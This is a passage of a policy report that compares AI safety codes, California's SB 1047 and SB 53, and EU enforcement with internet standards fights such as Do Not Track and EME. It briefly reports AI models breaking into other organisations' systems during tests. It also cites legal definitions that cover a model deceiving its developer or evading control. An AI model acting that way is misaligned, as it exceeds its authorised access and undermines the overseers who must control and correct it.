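The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries as signatories (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the talks.

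Researchers had a larger role than in the White House accord. About 50 people joined the discussions, including researchers and experts. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation, supported the result. Bengio had co-written the EU Code's safety rules. The companies promised outside testing and mechanisms for shutting models down. Macron also said that participants had backed faster sharing of alerts after serious incidents, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*.

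A shutdown mechanism is useful only if somebody decides to use it, and the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) sets no common level of risk at which a company should. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text was too weak. The declaration notes that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. This is true, but it is also a reason for shared limits, which the signatories left out.

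The Dumfries House Principles are vaguer still. King Charles met AI leaders at a Scottish estate in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, which runs discussions on international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors, along with people from government, universities, civil society and philanthropy.

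The 10 principles from King Charles's AI summit probably had the widest mix of contributors of the three texts from late 2026, but they contain the fewest practical commitments. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, reports that they describe caution at the frontier as common sense and ask for AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) adds that, under the principles, humans should remain responsible for the decisions with the greatest consequences. A company could agree with all of this without changing how it tests its models.

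The foundation wanted to describe values and limits that people could use to judge their choices, not to write rules, so it would be unfair to blame the contributors for the lack of a testing duty. The text's status is also uncertain, because LaCasse calls the companies signatories while the foundation's announcement describes them only as contributors.

### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, published their code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023. Government officials drafted it during Japan's presidency of the group. Outsiders had little time to influence it because the European Commission's survey on the accompanying draft principles was open for about a week.

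The eleven-part code names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also names harmful bias, privacy and threats to democratic values. Officials working with little input from campaigners listed both the catastrophic risks and the rights risks that later divided participants in the EU process.

A long list was easy to agree on because it required very little of companies. The code encourages them to combine internal tests with independent external tests, look for incidents after release and work towards sharing incident reports. It sets no deadlines or minimum number of tests. Its introduction states that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, but doesn't explain how to identify such systems or who should decide.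 It has no provision on protecting staff.

Following the code is voluntary. Since 2025, companies have been able to describe their practices in a questionnaire run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Outsiders can compare the answers, but a company that describes weak practices hasn't broken any rule.

### California's two attempts

California's legislature publishes each version of a bill, so anyone can trace what legislators removed, as they can with the EU Code. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, was one of the bill's sponsors, which in California are groups that propose a bill and help to promote it.

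The bill applied mainly to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It was about "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer would have had to:

- be able to shut a model down fully before starting to train it,
- keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm,
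- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 to check that it was complying,
- report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours, and
- refrain from retaliating against employees and contractors who reported dangers.

In August 2024, legislators dropped a planned state body for these models and limited the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". Anthropic had asked for several of these changes. The bill kept its audits and whistleblower protections, and both houses passed it.

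Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and might give the public a false sense of security. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill. Whatever persuaded Newsom, his refusal to sign was enough to block the strict provisions that the sponsors had got through the legislature. The chairs of the EU Code had a similar problem, since their text depended on companies' signatures.

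Newsom then asked three academics and policy experts, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise on rules for the most advanced models. Their group's final report, in June 2025, favoured transparency, outside assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but did not endorse a particular bill. Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's lead writers, was also a vice-chair of the EU Code's group on transparency and copyright.

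Wiener's second bill, SB 53, began in early 2025 with whistleblower protection and a plan for public computing power, but no audit rule. In July, after the expert report, Wiener expanded it to require published safety frameworks, incident reports and, from 2030, annual independent audits. Legislators removed the audit requirement in September, shortly before the final vote. The law requires large developers only to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

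The audit duty was therefore removed entirely. The shortage of qualified auditors doesn't explain this well, because the July version would have given companies and auditors more than four years to prepare. The risk of a second veto may be a better explanation, although the amendments alone aren't enough to confirm it. Newsom signed the bill, which Anthropic had endorsed, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

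Whistleblower protection survived in a narrower form. The early versions covered employees in general, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks. The final law's new protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If a chatbot engineer whose job doesn't include safety learns that a new model has helped a tester design a pathogen, the new protection doesn't apply, though California's general whistleblower law may still cover a report of illegal conduct.

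For the staff it covers, the law is much stronger than the EU Code, where non-retaliation survives only as an example of good company culture. The law protects them from retaliation if they reasonably believe the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company hasn't broken any law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. The third draft of the EU Code included a commitment that would have closed a similar gap in European law, but the chairs cut it. This difference may be due less to who took part than to the fact that a legislature can change employment law, while a voluntary code can only contain promises that companies choose to make.

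SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The list omits manipulation and discrimination, so the open legislative process produced a narrower set of risks than the G7's officials did.

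SB 53 is roughly as strict as the EU Code on incident reporting. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts as an incident, even if nobody is hurt, when it happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California therefore requires reports of some events that the EU Code would treat as near misses, and the Code's chairs weakened the duty to report those. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

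SB 53 has no general rule on when a developer must stop. But a large developer has to follow the safety framework it publishes, and the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that promises to halt at a certain threshold can therefore be penalized for continuing past it, which gives the company a reason not to make the promise.

### A standards committee

The CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 committee writes European AI standards. National standards bodies send experts to it, usually paid for by their employers, and the members work towards consensus. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 55 per cent of the committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies, and about 9 per cent represented civil society. These figures don't measure how much each member contributes, but a member whose employer pays for months of technical meetings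 has an advantage over a volunteer.

The committee hasn't produced rules on catastrophic risk comparable to the Code's, but this isn't evidence that its corporate members removed them. In 2023, the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as tools for hiring or credit decisions, and not on general-purpose models. The standards concern dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights, and their topics include risk management, data quality and human oversight. Outsiders generally can't read the working drafts, so they can't follow a clause from one version to the next as they can with the Code.

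The committee does show how slow consensus can be. It missed its original deadline of April 2025, while the chairs of the Code finished in under a year.

### The AI Office's second code

In November 2025, the AI Office began work on another voluntary code, for marking and labelling AI-generated content such as deepfakes. It kept most of the earlier method, including independent chairs, and published a first draft for comment in December.

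The main organisational change was to have two working groups, divided by legal duty. One covered companies that build image, audio, video and text generators, which must make their output detectable by machines. The other covered those who use the generators and may have to tell the public that content is artificial. This division suits the subject, since a newspaper and an AI developer have different duties, but it doesn't address the complaint that providers met privately with the chairs of the first code. There is no clear evidence that the AI Office changed its access rules in response.

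The labelling code doesn't cover catastrophic risk, so we could learn little about that subject from it even if the drafting process had been completely open. Companies also had less reason to fight over a duty to watermark videos, which would disrupt their plans much less than a duty to delay a model.

### What the comparison can show

These few texts differ in purpose, date and legal force as well as in who wrote them, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of participation. For example, the White House accord followed a series of incidents in which models broke into real systems during tests. Those incidents may explain its promise of audits better than the fact that only companies and the government negotiated it.

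In these cases, wider participation did not always produce stricter safety provisions. Civil society contributed to the Dumfries House Principles, which contain no duty to test, but not to the Seoul commitments, which contain a firm promise to stop.

Legal force fits some of the pattern better. In Seoul companies promised to halt, and in Washington they promised to hire auditors, but nobody could penalise them for breaking either promise. California's legislators removed the audits from the bill that became law, and the governor vetoed the bill that kept them. Incident reporting and staff protection show the opposite pattern. The most detailed duties on both are in California's bills and, for incident reporting, also in the EU Code. These duties cost a company less than a delayed release, and they are of little use without an authority that receives the reports or punishes retaliation.

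The table leaves out the standards committee and the labelling code, which don't cover catastrophic risks.

| Text | Outside testing | Halting conditions | Incident reporting | Staff protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, 2023 (voluntary) | Encouraged | General statement against unacceptable systems | Encouraged, no deadline | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 (voluntary) | "As appropriate" | No development or deployment above the company's own thresholds | No specific duty | None |
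| SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | Yearly audit of compliance | No release at unreasonable risk, and the ability to shut down | Within 72 hours | Employees and contractors |
| EU Code, 2025 (voluntary to sign) | Required before release, with exemptions: diluted | Company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable: strengthened, but with no named limit | First report within 2 to 15 days: strengthened | An example of good culture: diluted |
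| SB 53, 2025 (law) | Audits dropped, disclosure of outside evaluators' role | Company must follow its own framework | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | Employees responsible for safety risks |
| White House accord, 2026 (voluntary) | Outside auditor of safety controls | None | Separate instruction from the task force | None |
| Paris Call, 2026 (voluntary) | Promised | Shutdown mechanisms, no shared limits | Sharing of alerts | None reported |
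| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 (status unclear) | None | None, only a call for caution | None | None |

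## What does internet governance show about open participation?

Open participation gives outsiders a chance to improve a text, but on its own it rarely secures a protection that powerful companies oppose. Internet standards bodies invited outsiders into their discussions long before anyone wrote an AI safety code, and their public archives record what those outsiders achieved.

### How internet rules came to be made in open forums

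The academics who built the early internet couldn't force anyone to use their designs. They discussed an idea, wrote software to test it and waited to see whether others adopted it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the rules for moving data between computers, still works like this. It has no formal membership, and anyone can join its mailing lists. Its working groups look for "rough consensus" instead of counting votes, and a chair may ask the people in a meeting to hum for or against a proposal.

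The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages and browsers, adopted much of this culture but charges its member organisations a fee. In the disputes described here, its founder and director, Tim Berners-Lee, made the final decision when members could not agree.

In *‘Lowering your standards’?*, a doctoral thesis on W3C, Mason (2019) explains that standards bodies traditionally justified their authority by results. A standard was legitimate if it worked and developers used it. That test works well for a rule on displaying text but poorly for a rule on how much advertisers may learn about people, because those people don't decide whether a website adopts the rule.

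The US government also promoted "multistakeholder" talks on online privacy, in which companies, campaigners and officials would negotiate rules together (Tene and Hughes, 2014, *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*). Supporters expected the talks to be faster than legislation, draw on industry's expertise and win its cooperation. The EU later had similar hopes for its AI code.

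### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a browser setting. When a user switched it on, the browser sent every website a signal that the user didn't want advertisers to track them across the web. The signal was easy to send, but there was a dispute over what a website had to do when it received one.

Privacy groups led by CDT suggested a national Do Not Track list to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2007. The idea gained momentum in 2010, when the commission's chairman called for an industry-led scheme. A W3C working group of advertisers, browser makers, privacy advocates and academics first met in September 2011 and had until July 2012 to finish.

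More than two years later, the group still hadn't agreed on what "tracking" meant. Members also disagreed about technical facts. Yahoo's representative thought that scrambling the code that identifies a user was enough to separate the data from a real person. Computer scientists from Princeton and Stanford replied that the data was still personal if someone could work out whose it was.

In May 2012, Microsoft announced that its next browser would switch the setting on by default. The group then had to debate whether websites could ignore a signal that the user might never have chosen. Tene and Hughes think Microsoft's decision may have killed a process that was already stuck.

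The group rejected the advertisers' proposal in July 2013. According to a law firm's client briefing, Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013), the proposal would have limited how long companies could keep the exact addresses of pages a person visited, but still let them record that the person seemed "interested in travel".

Two weeks later Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher who had argued for strong privacy rules, resigned. In his letter, preserved in a reply by Chester (2013), he counted 10 meetings, 78 conference calls and 7,148 emails, and called the result "the absence of process". The Digital Advertising Alliance, the industry's main representative, left in September. Announcing its departure, Mastria (2013) quoted Mayer's complaint with approval and accused the group's former co-chair, Peter Swire, of abandoning W3C's procedures. Swire replied that the advertisers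 had picked these actions as "the most convenient excuse" for leaving (quoted in Hobaugh, 2013).

The remaining members finished the technical part, and W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018) reported that all the major browsers could send the signal. But the talks had dropped the duty to respect it, and websites and advertisers had little reason to do so. W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 because, as Jia (2019) told members, "adoption has not proceeded". Apple removed the setting from Safari the next month, according to the University of Oxford's *Do Not Track* (2020), which adds that the setting could help websites recognise a user.

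### Encrypted Media Extensions

Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) is a W3C standard that lets browsers play copy-protected films without a plug-in. Google, Microsoft and Netflix wrote the proposal, which W3C received in 2012. The standard connects a web page to separate, usually secret software that decrypts the film.

The secrecy created a legal problem for security researchers. A researcher who suspects that the decryption software lets criminals take over people's laptops may have to bypass the copy protection to find out. US law and similar laws elsewhere can prohibit this even if nobody copies a film.

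The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group and W3C member, first opposed the standard outright and then offered a compromise. It would drop its objections if members signed a covenant, a binding promise not to use these laws unless they also had another legal claim, such as copyright infringement. The EFF stressed that companies would keep all their rights to pursue pirates. The covenant would also have protected people who adapted videos for disabled viewers, for example with software that scans films for flashing lights which could trigger epileptic seizures.

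W3C and the EFF disagree about how the covenant failed. In 2016 W3C wrote that it had spent several months on the proposal and that a large majority of members did not want to accept it. The EFF's appeal argued that nobody had formally put the question to the members, and it asked for a poll (EFF 2017). Both accounts could be true, since an informal majority against one wording isn't a formal decision on the principle. Outsiders can't check because W3C kept the members' discussions confidential.

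Le Hégaret (2017), a W3C project leader, told the working group in January 2017 that staff had found no solution acceptable to both sides. W3C would instead publish guidelines on how companies should treat researchers who report flaws, using as a starting point the programme run by Netflix, one of the companies behind the standard.

Berners-Lee approved the standard in July. According to W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* (2017), members had started the work without any mention of a covenant, and a minority's later request for one should not block it. W3C recommended that companies not use the laws against researchers, but did not require a binding promise.

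The EFF gathered enough support to force the first appeal vote in W3C's history. In September 2017, 108 members voted to publish EME, 57 voted against and 20 abstained, and W3C published the standard (W3C, 2017). But the EFF had asked whether members should negotiate a covenant first, and a member who wanted both the standard and the covenant could not vote for both. The EFF then resigned, complaining that W3C had let one side of the debate decide.

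*Reflections on the EME debate*, by W3C's chief executive, credits the critics with improving the EME standard's security, privacy and accessibility. Berners-Lee also had the editors gather the scattered limits on decryption software into one section. These changes improved the standard but did not restrict what its corporate supporters could do in court.

W3C argued that protecting researchers was a matter for public policy, outside the scope of a technical body. This fairly describes its expertise, but a legal promise from members would not have been entirely new. W3C already had rules on how members could use their patents, and the EFF was asking it to extend those rules.

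The EU's AI code did better on a similar point by including a promise not to sue outside evaluators who follow the rules. The promise covers only evaluators the companies select, but the chairs could add it without a majority of companies approving it.

### NETmundial

In April 2014, Brazil hosted NETmundial, a two-day meeting in São Paulo on internet governance. It followed Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Governments, companies, technical experts, academics and campaigners took part, and people could comment online on a draft before the meeting.

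The final statement disappointed many campaigners on subjects including net neutrality and surveillance. They wanted it to endorse net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all traffic equally. Participants disagreed about including the term, so the statement listed it as a topic for later discussion, although it supported the free flow of lawful data. The statement also warned that mass and arbitrary surveillance undermines trust and called for a review of such practices under human rights law, but it did not condemn mass surveillance as a violation in itself.

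The third dispute was about intermediary liability, the legal responsibility of companies such as internet providers and video sites for what their users do. The drafters added a passage in favour of limiting this liability, which campaigners welcomed. But the passage also encouraged cooperation to deter illegal activity, and campaigners feared this would lead companies to police users without proper safeguards.

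NETmundial produced an agreed text in two days by leaving out or softening whatever participants couldn't agree on. The statement was also non-binding, so even a stronger sentence on surveillance would not have obliged any government to stop it.

### The Disinformation Code

Platforms and advertisers wrote the EU's first Code of Practice on Disinformation, from September 2018. A separate Sounding Board of media organisations, consumer groups, fact-checkers and academics could only comment on the text. It concluded that the code had no clear commitments, measurable goals or means of enforcement, and so did not amount to self-regulation.

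The 2022 revision was much more detailed, with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. Its 34 signatories now included fact-checkers and civil society groups. Wider participation and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms that legislators had agreed on two months earlier, may both have contributed to the added detail. The revised code was explicitly designed to fit that law, and companies had a new reason to show that they took disinformation seriously.

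The code's success so far may also have hurt its critics. Oleart and Bouza García (2025), in *From self to co-regulation in the EU's approach to disinformation*, traced EU policy from 2018 to 2025 through consultations, meeting records and interviews. They concluded that the platforms' early cooperation had sidelined regulatory alternatives. If so, the platforms had their greatest influence on the decision to have a code at all.

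The code became part of the DSA's framework on 1 July 2025. It is still voluntary, but the largest platforms that sign must pay for a yearly independent audit of their commitments. *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, explains that if a platform refuses the Commission's invitation to join a code and doesn't properly explain why, the refusal may count against it in an investigation. Signing doesn't guarantee that a platform complies with the law.

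Google, including YouTube, and Microsoft responded by withdrawing from commitments on fact-checking before the change took effect. They argued mainly that the audits would create legal risks. Interface was unconvinced, since the companies would now have to show that their own alternative measures complied with the law. But a company may prefer to defend measures it can change at will. Auditors also check only the commitments a company has not withdrawn from, so a platform can drop the hardest ones and still get a good audit.

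Twitter had already left the code completely in 2023, under Elon Musk. A Commission vice-president warned that regulators would examine the company "vigorously and urgently". According to Interface, the warning had produced no results by November 2025.

The first reports under the new arrangement cover July to December 2025. Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* (2026) notes that the Commission announced the reports' publication without assessing whether the companies had done enough.

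### Who can afford to take part

W3C charged large companies more than $68,000 for membership, smaller companies and large non-profits $7,900, and the smallest organisations $2,250. The chairs of the Do Not Track group could waive the fee for "invited experts", but in 2014 the group had only seven, three of them privacy advocates. It also listed 99 participants from 42 organisations.

Time was probably the greater barrier to taking part. By March 2014 the group had held 105 conference calls of about 90 minutes each, or nearly 160 hours. It also held meetings in the US and Europe, including in Brussels, Bellevue (near Seattle), Amsterdam and Berlin, according to W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group* records. Company lawyers attended as part of their jobs, while many advocates volunteered their time. Small businesses had the same difficulty, and some industry participants complained that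 a few multinationals had captured the group.

Advertisers could also be represented several times over. The Digital Advertising Alliance attended, as did its member trade associations and some of those associations' member companies. Mayer thought the aim was to make it very hard for the group to reach any agreement the advertisers disliked.

Tene and Hughes, who report this, interviewed six people, at least two of whom were officials involved in other privacy talks. Their account of the advertisers' motives therefore depends heavily on Mayer, an opponent. They also warn against treating industry as a single bloc, because some companies worried more about their competitors than about privacy advocates.

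Mason's figures on EME cover a larger sample, W3C's 423 members in December 2016. Of these, 292 represented companies (69 per cent), 64 were academic or research bodies, 35 were civil society groups (8 per cent) and 32 were governmental. Mason notes that a corporate majority isn't unusual, since companies account for more than 90 per cent of the members of some standards consortia.

The mailing lists had a narrow range of people too. Mason identified 80 people who had posted at least five messages about EME:

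- Four were women, and they wrote about 1 per cent of the messages.
- Forty-two were based in North America and 31 in Europe.
- One was based in Asia, one in South America and none in Africa, although W3C had 89 Asian member organisations.

These numbers measure who spoke, but they don't show whose positions prevailed. A civil society group with one good lawyer may achieve more than ten companies that repeat each other. But the covenant's supporters had to persuade a membership of mostly companies, some of which would have given up grounds for suing by agreeing.

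The EU's AI code eliminated fees and travel, the easiest barriers to remove, but following the drafts still took a great deal of time. Papaevangelou, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in *Shared responsibility, unequal power*, which maps the roles and resources of those who help to carry out four EU digital laws, including the AI Act. They argue that such arrangements favour industry and technical experts over public-interest groups, and that the remedy is to strengthen those groups while reducing companies' regulatory power. Because the study covers only roles and resources, it can't show whose views prevailed on a particular clause.

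### Consensus and the power to block

A consensus rule mostly protects whoever benefits if nothing changes, though it appears to protect minorities. While the Do Not Track group argued, advertisers could go on tracking people, so only the privacy advocates needed an agreement.

Nobody in the group knew exactly what consensus required. Under W3C's rules, it didn't mean unanimity, and a majority vote was a last resort. According to Mayer, the chairs at first wanted agreement among the tracking companies, browser makers and user advocates. Later the group sometimes polled members online, which gives a large delegation a clear advantage.

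The chairs had little power to end an argument. They could not write a compromise text themselves, and when Swire tried to push the group towards a decision, members on several sides questioned Swire's authority. In Tene and Hughes's other examples, such as the privacy talks run by California's Attorney General, the regulator wrote the text whether or not the participants agreed with it. The chairs of the EU's AI code had the same power, which probably explains much of why they finished and the Do Not Track group didn't.

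Commercial stakes seem to slow consensus. The economist Timothy Simcoe (2012) linked a slowdown in the IETF's production of standards between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts over who would gain as the internet became commercial.

The EME case shows that a body can also apply consensus unevenly. W3C dropped the covenant because members did not agree on it, but Berners-Lee published the standard without one even though members did not agree on that either. W3C argued that the group already had permission to write the standard, so the burden fell on those who wanted to add a condition. That rule gives whoever first defines the task an advantage that is very hard for later participants to overcome.

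In 2013 the chairs of W3C's working group on EME also asked participants to stop objecting on principle and to make only technical comments on the document. Mason calls this "internal exclusion", because people could join the discussion but not raise what they had come to discuss. Companies made a comparable argument against the EU's AI code when they said that a duty went beyond the AI Act. They were at least appealing to a law that elected legislators had passed, whereas W3C's chairs were interpreting the scope of their own group.

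### Who can afford to leave

The Do Not Track group lost more when the advertisers left than when Mayer, a critic, did, because the advertisers were the companies that would have had to obey the standard. The EFF's resignation had even less effect on EME than Mayer's departure had on Do Not Track, since almost all browsers had supported EME for some time.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, objected to EME on principle but announced in 2014 that it would adopt the standard, because otherwise its users would have to switch browsers to watch protected films. Although Mozilla made a browser, it had little power to block EME. A company can block a standard by refusing to use it only if the others need that company, and Google, Microsoft and Apple were already going ahead.

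A threat to leave is therefore better evidence of a participant's importance to the result than of the strength of its objections. Meta's importance gave its refusal to sign the EU's AI code some weight, but enough other large providers signed to keep the code in use.

### What a binding law changes

No law clearly required websites to obey Do Not Track. W3C extended the group's work partly to see whether the signal could help websites meet the EU's data protection rules on consent, but most companies met those rules in other ways.

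California's privacy law later required businesses to treat a similar browser signal, Global Privacy Control, as a valid request not to sell a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state's Attorney General accused it, among other things, of ignoring such signals. California's rule covers the sale and sharing of data rather than all tracking, but it is legally binding, which years of talks had failed to achieve for Do Not Track.

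The Disinformation Code is a reason not to expect too much from backing a voluntary code with law. If breaking a promise has consequences, companies have a reason to make fewer promises. A regulator can offset this by also placing burdens on companies that refuse to commit, such as demanding detailed proof that their alternative measures work. The DSA allows the Commission to do this, but a company that expects weak enforcement will still find it safer to withdraw.

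### Where the comparison with AI codes fails

An internet standard usually needs many adopters. Do Not Track would have done little if only the ten largest advertising companies had obeyed it, because hundreds of others could have kept collecting the same data. The safety rules in the EU's AI code, by contrast, apply to only a handful of providers. A regulator can meet all of them in a week and read every report they send. But a single refusal matters more when so few companies build the most capable models.

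Companies also have different reasons to adopt web standards and AI safety rules. Browser makers want a common standard because a film that plays in only one browser is bad for business. An AI developer gets no similar direct benefit when a rival tests whether its models could help someone make biological weapons. The developer may want its rivals to bear the same costs, but equally light rules would achieve that as well as equally strict ones.

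A website that ignored Do Not Track usually lost nothing, whereas an AI provider that refuses to sign the EU's code is still bound by the AI Act. Delay was therefore less useful to AI providers. The Act's duties would begin on schedule even if the chairs hadn't finished the code, while the Do Not Track group's deadlines moved from January 2012 to July 2013 without any consequence for the advertisers.

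The IETF tends to settle arguments by testing working software, which is little help with the hardest questions in an AI code. Engineers can check fairly quickly whether a browser sends a signal or plays a film, but no comparable test can establish that a company has correctly assessed the risk of losing control of its model. Waiting to see what works is also more dangerous with AI, because a mass-casualty attack cannot be reversed in the way that a bad web standard can be replaced.

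## What happened to the Code once companies had signed it?

Most leading Western developers signed the Code, but parts of it are still open to interpretation. The AI Office discusses the vaguer clauses with the signatories, while campaigners and researchers advise through other bodies. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies told EU officials, but the AI Office found their disclosures insufficient and asked for more.

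### Signatures and approval

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and the list has no Chinese developers. An earlier version of the Commission's list had 28 names, eight of which are no longer there, and one name has been added since. The Commission doesn't explain the changes. They hardly affect the safety rules, because none of the eight was a major developer.

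Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. This choice implies that the safety rules were not xAI's main obstacle to signing the full Code.

The Commission and the AI Board also found the Code adequate, so providers can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. But the vague wording remains, so companies still have to decide what counts as an "appropriate" safety margin or a "material" increase in risk, and the AI Office has to decide whether it agrees.

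### Who interprets the vague words

| Source of interpretation | Who takes part | Open to civil society and safety researchers? |
|---|---|---|
| Signatory Taskforce | Signatories, with the AI Office as chair | No |
| Advisory Forum | Commercial and non-commercial members | Yes, if the Commission appoints them |
| Scientific Panel | 60 independent experts | Yes, for researchers as individuals |
| Studies published by the Commission | Their writers | No standing role |

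The taskforce works most directly on the text, because its purpose is to help signatories apply the Code consistently. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, it discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which some companies want in their safety frameworks. For example, if a rival releases a model that can plan serious cyberattacks and has few safeguards, a company with an equally dangerous model might argue that releasing it would add little to the existing danger.

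The Code contains no exception for competition, although companies choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office told signatories to use clauses that make an exception for competition only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This limits the clauses but also implies that they are sometimes legitimate. Safety researchers, who were not in the meeting, would probably have objected to that implication.

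Civil society has a formal role in the Advisory Forum, which advises on the whole Act. In November 2026 its members elected two co-chairs for two-year terms (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata represents commercial views. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT, who had argued in 2025 for putting rights risks back on the mandatory list, represents non-commercial ones. The AI Office briefed the members on enforcement and recent incidents, and they considered AI companions and AI agents as subjects for future advice. The forum gives rights groups more equal standing than they had during the drafting, but it can only advise, and it had only just adopted its rules of procedure.

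Safety researchers have a better route through the Scientific Panel, which supports the AI Office and national authorities in enforcing the Act. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, has long worked on catastrophic risks at Cambridge. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. These alerts partly replace the early warnings that the Code's first draft would have required from companies. But the panel can warn only about dangers it knows of, and a company will usually know about its own unreleased models first.

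The European Commission also publishes studies on how to read particular clauses. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8, which covers who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. It focuses on the measure that divides this responsibility into four parts: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The study examines the clause's wording, purpose and related law, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a checklist for companies.

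The study isn't binding, but a company that ignores a checklist published by its regulator will need a good explanation. The study focuses less on the measure on "healthy risk culture", which includes the Code's only remaining text on retaliation against staff and arguably needs interpretation just as much.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, which gave providers a year to prepare. Enforcement starts in 2027 for models already on the market when the duties began, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

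The AI Office has few people for this work. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the office had 145 staff in July, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The chairs had wanted 100 people working on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 employees, but that depends on the EU's 2027 budget.

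The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes the supervision before these requests as very cooperative.

Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv in an interview that the Commission had asked companies how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It also asked how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission sent no request to some providers because it had already been in close contact with them.

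The question about evaluators concerns one of the vaguest parts of the Code's outside testing rule, the promise of "appropriate" access for evaluators. The answers should let the AI Office compare companies and decide what it considers appropriate. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

Rights groups and safety researchers also disagree about what to enforce first. In *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (Bertuzzi, 2026), Lazaro Cabrera says the Commission must not spend its resources "solely" on cyber offence and loss of control. Chloé Touzet of the safety organisation SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks. But Touzet also warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because there had been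 no visible "warning shot". The office could satisfy both by examining a few companies for a wide range of risks, but each additional risk takes time from a small staff.

The Commission has not publicly adopted the chairs' proposal to limit the duties to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. When enforcement began, its announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), named "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four risks on the mandatory list. The announcement doesn't change the Code, but it would make it harder for a company to argue that discrimination can never be a systemic risk.

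The same announcement introduced a secure tool for people who work with providers to report possible violations of the Act. The drafters had removed the commitment to remind staff every year of such a channel, so some employees may never hear of the tool. Like the EU's whistleblower directive, the tool also covers only violations.

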